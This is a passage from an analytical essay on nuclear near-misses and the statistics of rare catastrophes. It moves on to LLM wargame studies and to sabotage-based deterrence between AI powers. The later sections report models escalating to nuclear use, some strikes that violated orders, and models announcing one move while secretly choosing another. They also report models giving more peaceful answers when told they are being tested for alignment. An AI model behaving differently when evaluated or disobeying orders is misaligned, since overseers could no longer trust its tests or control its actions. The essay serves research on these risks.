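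Soviet military writing from the time also fits the idea that some officers were uneasy. The National Security Archive quotes a February 1984 article in a confidential military journal, in which a Soviet colonel reviewed NATO's exercises of the previous year. He wrote that they had come so close to real combat conditions that it was hard to tell training from "actual preparation of large-scale aggression". The Archive also published a CIA study which found that Soviet doctrine had "a strong bias for preemption", because its planners believed that whoever struck first could gain a decisive advantage. Under such a doctrine, a false belief that an attack was imminent would have been extremely dangerous.

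### The case that nothing much happened

American intelligence agencies concluded within months that the Soviets did not fear an immediate war. The main estimate, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984), treated Soviet talk of war as propaganda meant to discredit American policy and encourage the peace movement. Its analysts pointed out that Moscow had put only selected air units on heightened readiness. A government that expected a nuclear attack would presumably have alerted its missiles and armies too. Fritz Ermarth, the official responsible for the estimate, later described the Soviets as "just rattling their pots and pans".

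The CIA's *Monthly Forecast and Warning Report* records a discussion of the Soviet war talk in which most participants saw manipulation rather than fear, but one strongly disagreed.

The advisory board criticized the estimates more for their confidence than for their conclusion. It wanted analysts to set out three explanations: propaganda, a power struggle in Moscow, and real fear. They should then have judged how likely each was and how much harm would follow from wrongly dismissing it. If analysts thought real fear was only 10 percent likely, but that wrongly dismissing it would do 100 times as much harm as wrongly dismissing propaganda, real fear would deserve most of their attention.

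Miles had access to archives in former Warsaw Pact countries, which neither the estimates nor the board had. The East German military overview noted that the nuclear part of the script served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave Able Archer little more than a page. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. A general on the Soviet General Staff recalled that Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize a real order to release weapons.

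The Soviet leadership also behaved as if nothing had happened. The Politburo, which ran the country, held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. At the following meeting it decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down the next foreign aircraft to stray across the border, which would have been an odd decision if its members had just feared a nuclear attack. Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits to his sickbed, and no one has found Gordievsky's telegram. Several senior officers and officials later said that nobody had expected an attack, and some said they had never heard of the exercise.

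I find this persuasive about the Politburo but less so about the armed forces, because the KGB's archives have never been generally open to historians and retired generals may not want to admit that an exercise frightened them. Miles also argues that the Soviets lifted the alert on 9 November, just as the exercise's script turned to nuclear weapons, which would be strange if they feared a real strike. The advisory board's dates fit this argument less well, since it found that the suspension of flights lasted until 10 November and that the alert had evidently ended by the 11th.

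In *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, a War on the Rocks article responding to the release of Perroots's memorandum, Miles (2021) objected that a heightened alert doesn't prove that crews had loaded live nuclear weapons. This is a fair criticism of Kaplan, who reported that crews had put nuclear bombs on several aircraft. The memorandum describes preparations for using nuclear weapons and includes a guess that one squadron had a wartime load, but it contains no report of anyone seeing a nuclear bomb on an aircraft.

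Miles's other main objection is weaker. He argues that Perroots changed his mind years later because of Gordievsky rather than new information about Soviet forces. But Perroots wrote that the intelligence report of December 1983, combined with the earlier one, already presented "a much more ominous picture".

### What the two camps dispute

People who argue about whether the "war scare" was real are often arguing about different claims.

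| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Some Soviet air units went on an unusual alert | Intercepted Soviet messages | Very little. Sceptics dispute what the alert meant and whether crews loaded nuclear weapons |
| Soviet leaders feared that the exercise hid an attack | Gordievsky's telegram, the secrecy of the alert and angry speeches by Soviet officials | Politburo records, calm reports from Soviet allies and later denials by senior officers |
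| Soviet leaders intended to strike first | A military doctrine that favored preemption, and armed aircraft on alert | No known order or discussion of a first strike, and no sign of a general mobilization |

The first claim is well established. The second is unproven and probably false for the Politburo, though some military commanders may well have been worried. The third has almost no support. Headlines saying that the world nearly ended in 1983 usually use evidence for the first claim to suggest the third.

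But an accidental war could have started even if both of the last two claims were false at first. Soviet aircraft were armed and an American general was considering an alert, so fear could have spread upward from the local commanders. The American alert never came, so Politburo records from after the exercise can't show how its members would have reacted to one.

The apparent lack of a wider Soviet mobilization is also weaker evidence than it seems, because American intelligence took about a week to notice that Soviet air units had stopped flying. Perroots thought that people who were sure they would have detected a wider alert might be "whistling through the graveyard".

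The sceptics' account doesn't offer optimists much comfort either. In *Article Review 1024*, a favorable review of Miles's work, Torigian (2021) warns against treating Able Archer as proof that nuclear powers are safe because their leaders don't want war. If the Soviets knew it was an exercise, it didn't seriously test whether deterrence would hold in a crisis.

### What changed in American policy

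On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them the United States had no such intention. That day he discussed new channels to Moscow with Secretary of State George Shultz, and senior officials met the next morning to consider reopening talks. In January 1984 Reagan gave a much more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union.

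Kaplan gives Able Archer much of the credit for this change. According to the *Editorial Note*, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, denied this in 1988, saying that Reagan had always planned to build up American strength first and negotiate later, and that neither Gordievsky's reports nor the Soviet war talk had changed the policy. But Kaplan quotes a later recollection in which McFarlane said that Reagan read Gordievsky's reports with "genuine anxiety".

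The diary entry doesn't mention the exercise, and Reagan called the Soviet actions "really scary" only in June 1984, five months after the speech. It seems most likely that concern about Soviet fears encouraged a change Reagan already wanted to make. That concern could have mattered even if Miles is right that the Soviets were calm, since Reagan acted on what he believed.

Officials also began to think more about how exercises looked from Moscow. According to the National Security Archive, a heavily censored CIA memorandum from March 1984 shows that some officials wanted to warn the Soviets before future nuclear exercises. Colin Powell, then a military assistant at the Pentagon, cautioned that the Soviets might take another exercise in 1984 as a sign that the United States intended to use nuclear weapons. Perroots made sure that an intelligence center in West Germany would receive the kind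 of secret report that had been missing in November 1983. He also suggested moving Able Archer away from the Soviet holiday on 7 November, because the overlap made real warning signs hard to recognize.

### Why the case is still open

In *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*, in the Washington Post, Jones reports that the volume containing Perroots's memorandum disappeared from the State Department's website in 2022 and returned in January 2025 without its 15 pages about Able Archer. A comparison of the department's other historical volumes with archived copies found no similar deletion.

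The department gave no public explanation when it removed the pages. It later told Jones it had done so because the courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original memorandum to the National Security Archive. But the appeals court ruled in 2024, two years after the volume disappeared, and didn't mention removing anything already published. In November 2025 the Archive published the missing pages in *The Censored History of Able Archer 83*.

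To settle the argument, historians would need the KGB's telegrams from that week and the orders that put the air units on alert, and most of these records are in Russia. Until historians have them, Able Archer is best described as a possible near-miss.

Even on the sceptics' account, the exercise shows how little people can tell about the risk of a routine event while carrying it out. The Americans knew they weren't going to attack, so a Soviet alert seemed to them an unlikely response to a harmless annual drill. The advisory board considered it a serious mistake to assume that an adversary shares one's own certainty about one's intentions. The Soviets had to judge the drill from intercepted messages, aircraft movements and reports by KGB officers who were telling Moscow what it wanted to hear.

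Better intelligence could have made things worse in this case. Perroots recommended doing nothing partly because the report on nuclear preparations in Poland hadn't reached him. The CIA officials who answered his memorandum noted his concern that another officer, even with better information, might recommend a precautionary alert with serious consequences. Knowing that Soviet aircraft were armed would have given Minter and Perroots a reason to arm American ones. Nobody had told them that the Soviets might be arming out of fear, which they would have needed to know to see why arming American aircraft was dangerous.

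## Other nuclear crises, and what near-misses can prove

In 1983 the Americans may have alarmed a rival with an event they thought harmless. Governments in other nuclear crises misjudged the threshold in different ways, and some of those crises are better documented.

### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union was installing in Cuba. President Kennedy put a naval blockade around the island while his advisers debated an attack. They didn't know that Soviet forces there also had 98 tactical nuclear warheads, smaller weapons meant for use in battle.

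The National Security Archive (2013) traced these warheads through Soviet military documents: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range rockets and six bombs for aircraft. American analysts mistook the cruise missiles for non-nuclear coastal-defense missiles. They recognized the rocket launchers in photographs, but planners discounted the possibility that the launchers had nuclear warheads or that anyone would use them. In remarks published by the Carnegie Endowment (2001), Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said the CIA had believed there were no nuclear warheads in Cuba at all, and that most of Kennedy's advisers recommended an attack only because they believed this too. The National Security Archive found instead that planners assumed the long-range missiles had their warheads. In either case, American troops landing in Cuba would have faced nuclear weapons that their commanders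 had not planned for.

It is less certain whether the Soviets would have fired. Local commanders could physically launch the tactical weapons, and several later said they had oral permission to do so if the Americans invaded. The Soviet defense minister never signed the written version of that permission, and on 27 October Moscow forbade any use without its approval. The National Security Archive concludes that the Soviets would very probably have used the weapons against a landing, partly because the ban suggests Moscow feared that commanders might fire. But commanders who obeyed the ban would have waited for orders.

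American officials learned about the tactical warheads only in 1992, from Soviet veterans at a conference in Havana. They had long believed that the danger ended on 28 October 1962, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. The tactical warheads, which the United States had never asked the Soviets to remove, stayed until 1 December. For several weeks Soviet leaders meant to leave the warheads in Cuba, but Khrushchev's envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, talked them out of it after finding Fidel Castro too unpredictable.

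The Americans also misjudged the submarines they were hunting. Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo, and the US Navy forced three of them to the surface. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the Navy didn't know about the torpedo on the last of these three when it forced that submarine up on 31 October. Destroyers dropped small practice depth charges to signal a submarine to surface. Washington had explained this signal to Moscow, but according to *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), nobody passed the explanation on to the submarines.

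Submarine B-59 surfaced on the night of 27 October to charge its batteries. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 meters overhead with searchlights on, firing cannon past the hull. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine, later told the National Security Archive that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had started. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signaling and calmed Savitsky before the order reached the torpedo crew.

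Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio-intercept team aboard, said the outburst came before the submarine surfaced. In his account, published in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky shouted "We will die, but we will sink them all", then consulted Arkhipov and another officer and decided to surface. Neither Ketov nor Orlov witnessed the scene on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only public talk about it he left out his own part and discussed an attack only as something that could have happened. The commanders' report to Moscow didn't mention the incident.

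### Kargil in 1999 and the fighting of May 2025

Early in 1999 Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons the year before. The operation closely resembled the border seizure in Snyder's argument. India fought back with infantry, artillery and aircraft but ordered its forces not to cross the line. Pakistan withdrew in July under American pressure. Lewis and colleagues note that Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, denied ordering the country's missile forces to prepare, which raised doubts about who controlled them.

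India showed much less restraint in 2025. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people in Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck nine sites it described as terrorist camps. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) calls what followed the first drone war between the two countries. For the first time, India also fired cruise missiles at Pakistan, and Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India. Fewer than 200 people died before a ceasefire on 10 May, far fewer than at Kargil, but by then India had attacked 11 military sites across Pakistan, most of them air bases.

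Both conflicts fit the stability-instability paradox on the surface, since the two sides fought and neither used a nuclear weapon. McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts and former officials from the two countries for *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, and concludes that both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and thought they could control the escalation, so they took bigger conventional risks. Most Pakistani experts reject this description. They say Pakistan threatens nuclear use to leave no room for a conventional attack.

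India concluded from the four-day crisis that it had room to strike below the nuclear threshold, while Pakistan concluded that it had denied India that room. One of McClafferty's interviewees called this mismatch "one of the most alarming elements" of the crisis. If both governments act on these conclusions, India will strike harder next time and Pakistan will respond faster.

India and Pakistan were already misreading each other during the fighting. Pakistan publicly denied its first drone attacks, so when India retaliated on 8 May, many Pakistanis saw it as new aggression. India said it had responded in kind, but it had hit targets in Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities, after Pakistan attacked much smaller Indian cities. Two nights later India struck the Nur Khan air base, which BusinessWorld places just over a mile from the headquarters responsible for Pakistan's nuclear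 planning. Christopher Clary, who wrote the Stimson Center's account, told reporters that the strike may have looked more dangerous than India intended. Later that morning Pakistan's head of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart, who was in a meeting, and the two spoke four hours later.

It is unclear how close this came to nuclear war. Vice President JD Vance first called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business", then phoned India's prime minister a day later because of intelligence that remains secret. President Trump has since claimed that it would have been a nuclear war without American help, and *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) says he "had a point". The Stimson Center, however, judged that nuclear war was not imminent and that the two sides made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises.

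American officials pressed for an end to both conflicts, so mutual fear wasn't the only thing that kept them limited. The limits also loosened over time. India stayed on its own side of the line in 1999, bombed a single target inside Pakistan in 2019 and hit air bases across the country in 2025. Pakistan's threshold depends on its leaders, its weapons and how much humiliation it has already absorbed, unlike the fixed threshold in Tsur and Zemel's models. Surviving one round of strikes therefore doesn't prove that the same strikes would be safe again.

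### Russian red lines in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face "consequences you have never seen in history" (translation quoted in *Just Like Yesterday*, 2023). More specific warnings followed, and Ukraine and its supporters crossed those lines one at a time.

| Russian warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2022: Putin promises to defend Russian territory by all available means, then annexes four Ukrainian regions | Ukraine retakes the city of Kherson, in one of those regions, in November 2022 |
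| September 2022: the foreign ministry calls longer-range American missiles a red line | Britain sends longer-range missiles in May 2023, and the United States follows in October |
| July 2023: the foreign minister says Russia will regard F-16 fighters as a nuclear threat | Ukraine receives F-16s in the summer of 2024 |
| September 2024: Putin says that Western missile strikes deep inside Russia would put NATO at war with it | Ukraine fires American missiles into Russia in November 2024 |

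In August 2024 Ukrainian troops also occupied part of Russia's Kursk region. President Zelensky said the operation showed that the idea of Russian red lines was naive. Russia responded to the missile strikes that November by loosening its stated conditions for nuclear use and firing a new ballistic missile without a nuclear warhead at the city of Dnipro.

Western governments seem to have made the opposite mistake from the Americans in Cuba. They held back weapons from Ukraine for months or years to avoid crossing lines that turned out not to trigger nuclear use. But William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a "genuine risk" of tactical nuclear use in the autumn of 2022. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that year that American intelligence had put the chance at 50 percent if Ukraine surrounded the Russian army at Kherson. The army escaped across the river,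 so nobody found out whether the estimate was right.

Officials therefore worried most about a possible defeat on the battlefield, not the delivery of any particular weapon. Russia's public warnings were a poor guide to its real red line. The slow pace may also have helped by giving Russia time to get used to each step. Russia tolerated all of these steps over two years, but it might not have tolerated them in a single week.

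### What a near-miss is evidence of

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that safeguards can cause accidents. During the Cuban crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

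Lewis and colleagues examined 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 and concluded that the risk of nuclear use by mistake was higher than people had thought. They found that individuals had repeatedly prevented disaster by using their judgment, often against the rules. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, reviewed 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded nearly the opposite. In his view, the people in charge of nuclear weapons have almost always been careful, and the world did not need luck to survive.

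The same near-miss can be evidence both of danger and of working safeguards. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning computers report a Soviet attack. A senator who was present remembered that "panic broke out" for about six minutes, until the staff found the error. The incident shows that a tape could start a nuclear alert, and also that the staff could catch the mistake in time. A fair way to judge such cases is to ask whether whatever prevented disaster was meant to do so. In 1979 the staff had other sensors intended for checking such warnings, whereas nobody had planned for a signaling officer to block the stairs on the submarine B-59.

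Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Rowan's *A Perfect Record* quotes a former US Air Force chief of staff who put the possibility of launching a missile without the president's authorization "as close to zero as anything I can imagine". McNamara and William Perry, another former defense secretary, stressed the role of luck. All three could be right, because locks and codes that stop a rogue officer don't stop a misinformed president.

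Near-misses alone can't show how large the risk is. Airline regulators can compare near-collisions with actual collisions and estimate how often a close call becomes a collision. Nuclear historians have near-misses but no accidental wars, so they can only rule out the highest estimates. If each of the 13 incidents had carried a 50 percent risk of war, the chance of getting through all of them would have been 1 in 8,192. At 10 percent each it would have been 25 percent, and at 1 percent it would have been 88 percent, so the absence of war does little to distinguish between those two risks.

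Finding more near-misses therefore doesn't necessarily mean the danger was greater. With 13 incidents and no war, the average risk per incident could be as high as 21 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. With 130 incidents and no war, the limit would be about 2 percent. Newly opened archives may show many new ways for a war to start while also showing that the typical incident was less dangerous than it looked.

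### Eighty years without a nuclear war

The length of the record sets a similar limit on the annual risk. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same number *p* every year and the years are independent. The chance of *n* years without one is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest risk that is compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

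Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For 80 years it gives 3.75 percent, and the exact formula gives about 3.7 percent. If the annual risk were any higher, a clean run of 80 years would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The record therefore can't rule out values up to that point, but this doesn't mean that the risk is probably close to 3.7 percent, or that there is a 95 percent chance it is lower.

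That limit is very loose. At 3.7 percent a year, a nuclear war would come after 27 years on average, and the chance of one in the next 50 years would be about 85 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance over 50 years would be about 5 percent. Eighty years without a nuclear war are compatible with both rates. It would take about 3,000 years without one to show from the record alone that the annual risk is below 0.1 percent. The record is more useful against very high estimates. Hellman (2020) calls 10 percent a year almost surely too high, and at that rate the chance of 80 years without a nuclear war would be about 1 in 4,600.

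Survivorship bias weakens the evidence further. Imagine 1,000 worlds that each face a 3.7 percent risk of nuclear war every year. After 80 years, about 49 of them have had no war. Some historians in those worlds would cite this as proof that deterrence works, while the other 951 worlds may have no historians left. If nuclear war always killed everyone, every historian would find a clean record no matter how high the risk had been. Philosophers disagree about how much this should weaken the evidence, but it matters less for smaller disasters. A single tactical weapon fired at Kherson would have left plenty of witnesses, so the absence of any such attack since 1945 is evidence that governments are reluctant to make one.

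The assumption of constant risk is also wrong, since the danger came mostly in short crises. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, questions how serious the threat behind the Cuban crisis was, but quotes Kennedy's own estimate that the chance of war was "between one in three and even". If Kennedy was right, those two weeks carried as much risk as 11 to 18 years at 3.7 percent a year. Calm years would then be weak evidence of how governments would cope with another such crisis.

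The same arithmetic applies to red lines. Counting Kursk, Ukraine and its supporters took five steps that Russia had warned against, and none led to nuclear use. That record is compatible with a risk of up to 45 percent at each step. The steps weren't independent, and Western governments learned something about Russia's intentions from its restraint after the early ones, but five steps are limited evidence that a sixth would be safe.

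### How far the nuclear analogy reaches

A nuclear explosion is impossible to miss, so everyone agrees that there have been no nuclear attacks since 1945. There is no such count for AI. If a catastrophe can already be pending, as in Liski and Salanié's model, the rule of three sets the upper limit on the risk too low. Even without a delay, the record is short. If AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe had existed for three years without causing one, that record would be compatible with an annual risk of up to 63 percent. The systems also change so much from one year to the next that the early years may be weak evidence about the latest models.

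Nuclear weapons are also physical objects that a few governments own and guard, and their basic effects have been known since 1945. An AI company may not know what its own model can do, especially if the model improves gradually. The closest nuclear parallel is Cuba, where the Americans planned an attack without knowing what warheads the Soviets already had there, though the Soviets themselves knew.

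Governments also give up less by relying on deterrence than AI companies would by showing restraint. A state can keep its nuclear weapons for decades without firing them and still get most of what it wants from them. A company earns money from a capable model mainly by using it or selling access to it, so it loses most of that income if it leaves the model unused.

AI may be easier to learn from than nuclear crises in one respect. AI systems fail often and usually on a small scale, as in the Hugging Face hack, so researchers can count actual accidents as well as near-misses. These accidents could help them estimate the risk of a larger disaster that would happen in much the same way, but would help far less with a system that behaved well until it could do serious damage.

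## Simulated crises and the problem of unclear red lines between AI powers

Nuclear history offers only a handful of crises to study, but researchers can simulate more by having language models play the leaders. These simulations have practical relevance because defense and foreign-policy organizations have begun to use such models. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a leader who relies on a model that misreads a rival could still cross the rival's red line without knowing it. A crisis could also arise over AI development itself if states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects and nobody knows which projects would provoke an attack.

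### Early games between language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes 150 games run with five models from 2023. In each game, copies of one model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. Some games began peacefully, some after an invasion and some after a cyberattack.

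GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the games that began peacefully, about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, an average of 1.2 per game. The share was about 7 percent for a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. All five models built up their armed forces, and violence often rose suddenly, in ways the researchers couldn't predict. In one game, a country run by GPT-3.5 launched a full nuclear attack on a rival because the rival had acquired nuclear weapons.

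Rivera and colleagues measured how severe the actions were, but not whether the countries understood each other's intentions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that violated orders, and found that models with stronger reasoning were no safer.

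### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, did study whether models misread their opponents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both players did the following at the same time:

1. They assessed the situation and the opponent.
2. They predicted the opponent's next move.
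3. They announced a move and then secretly chose one, which could be different. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one. The opponent saw the action but could not see that it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and strategic nuclear threats occurred in 76 percent. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

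The models usually predicted each other fairly well, but some of their mistakes came at critical moments. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four of those it played against other models. It used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of its games without a deadline, but in every game that had one. This change surprised opponents who had learned to expect restraint. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took an empty nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. On the last turn of another game, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign.

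One of Payne's other examples of misreading is less convincing. Gemini predicted a nuclear threat, which was close to the move GPT-5.2 chose, a final nuclear warning. An accident then turned that warning into all-out war. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games and could only make a move more violent, so the rules pushed the games toward escalation. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on LessWrong, also questions this part of the design.

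The games give mixed evidence on whether shared danger restrains rivals. When Claude played itself, each side found the other's threats highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use by turn 4. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signaling. Each model played itself only once, so these games show that both outcomes are possible but not which is typical.

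### Why other studies found less nuclear use

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected results like Payne's but didn't get them at first. Their models played two nuclear powers in a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let players invent moves instead of choosing from a list, and don't know which difference from Payne's games mattered.

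Payne's scenarios did put pressure on the players. In one, a rising power learned that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this as a reason to press its advantage. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) provides more evidence that deadlines are dangerous. In its basic game, 65 percent of runs ended in war, compared with all of them when the players knew the game would last exactly ten rounds.

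Jensen and colleagues tested eight models without an opponent. They gave the models 151 crisis and arms-control scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose from five options, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Each model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time but chose nuclear threats 8 to 22 percent of the time.

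Part of the gap between 2 percent and 95 percent arises because the first figure is a share of answers and the second is a share of games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried a 2 percent chance of a nuclear attack, 47 percent of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's deadlines and goals, and from opponents who escalated in return. Differences between models can't explain all of it, because both studies used GPT-5.2.

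Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A government that relied on such a model might not know its own red line, and a rival would be even less likely to work it out.

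### Comparisons with people

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president in a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait, during which an AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Chinese militia members. None of the 21 possible actions was nuclear.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on ten and the newer GPT-4o on nine. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. The discussions the models simulated among team members were implausibly harmonious. It made no significant difference whether the models were told that the team members were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. That is worrying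 for anyone who wants a model to predict how a particular rival will act, though these older models may be a poor guide to current ones.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models against groups of students in four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 percent in the second. Both the students and the models tended to choose harsher actions in the second round, and Claude and Gemini changed the most. A model that resembles human advisers at the start of a crisis may therefore stop resembling them as the crisis develops.

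### What games without real stakes can show

Neither models nor human experts suffer real losses when they lose a simulated war. League and Dawson note that human wargames also encourage players to act when real leaders would not. Comparisons between the two therefore show whether models play a game the way people do, not how either would behave with a real country at stake.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between models provide data about models, not about human leaders. They aren't surprised that models escalate, because the models' training texts contain much more about threats and resolve than about backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. League and Dawson think the goals set by the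 game may matter more, though both explanations could be right.

The rate of nuclear use in a game depends heavily on its designer's choices, so Payne's 95 percent figure can't be used to estimate the odds of a real war. The games are better evidence of what can go wrong and what triggers it, such as a deadline that makes a cautious model aggressive. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, accordingly recommends wargames as stress tests but says they cannot establish that a model is safe to use.

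A reassuring result is especially weak evidence if signs of testing may have affected the model's answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. When the prompt began by stating that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's score fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's went from 26.8 to almost zero. The models also gave less weight to the chance of winning. An obvious safety test could therefore make a model look more peaceful than it would be in use, though this result doesn't prove that any model was being deceptive.

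### Deterrence by sabotage

AI could also start a crisis without advising anyone, if one state fears what another is building. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no superpower will let a rival get far ahead in AI, because the rival could lose control of a very powerful system and endanger everyone, or keep control and might then be able to dominate everyone else. They expect states to disable AI projects that threaten them, and say the fear of this should deter rivals from starting such projects. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

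*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of possible attacks, from hacking and tampering with a model to destroying data centers or the factories that supply their chips. It says that deterrence would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. The precedents it cites include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Neither campaign started a major war at the time, which supports the proposal, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

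Deterrence by sabotage requires a state to act earlier than nuclear deterrence does. A state with second-strike forces can wait until it is sure it has been attacked, because it can still retaliate. A state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, while the evidence is still incomplete, so it risks either attacking a harmless project or waiting too long for certainty.

### Where the red line would be

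For MAIM to work, rivals need to know which projects would provoke an attack. A limit on computing power would be fairly easy to monitor, because large data centers need a lot of chips and electricity. But the same training run could produce a model that writes business software and one that attacks military networks. Monitoring computing power would also reveal little about improvements in the software used to train models.

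The line could instead be the point at which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. This is closer to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear, but the shift happens gradually and inside companies. Amodei says this process has already begun, so a strict version of the line would have been crossed.

A third possibility is to forbid too large a lead. But a lead depends on both sides, so a project could cross the line just because its rival suffered a setback. Proving that its project was safe would not help the leading state much, because under the logic of MAIM, a powerful AI system that its owner fully controls is also a reason for sabotage.

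Even a well-chosen red line is useless if the rival can't see when a project crosses it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges. A state will not deter a dangerous project it fails to notice, and it may start a conflict if it mistakes a harmless project for a dangerous one.

States also have reasons not to say exactly where their red lines are. A rival that knows the exact line knows how far it can safely go, and India's growing use of force against Pakistan suggests that rivals do test how far they can go. A vague line might encourage caution, but a rival could also cross it by accident.

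*Against racing to AGI* raises the problem that good defenses could make MAIM more dangerous. If better surveillance makes secret sabotage impossible and AI projects become resistant to cyberattacks, the only remaining threat is a missile strike. A state would then have to choose between accepting a rival's project and starting an open war.

In a 2025 essay replying to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that states will be tempted to sabotage threatening AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and that the right safeguards could turn this temptation into a more stable form of deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* agrees that threats of sabotage may be the default. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is a good answer to anyone who compares MAIM with a world in which nobody considers sabotage. But if the temptation exists anyway, states are already at risk of crossing each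 other's unstated lines, and the essay doesn't specify where those lines are.

### A commercial project mistaken for a bid for dominance

Suppose a company in state A wants to build a better business assistant and begins a training run ten times larger than any before. State B's analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that the run is really a bid for a decisive lead.

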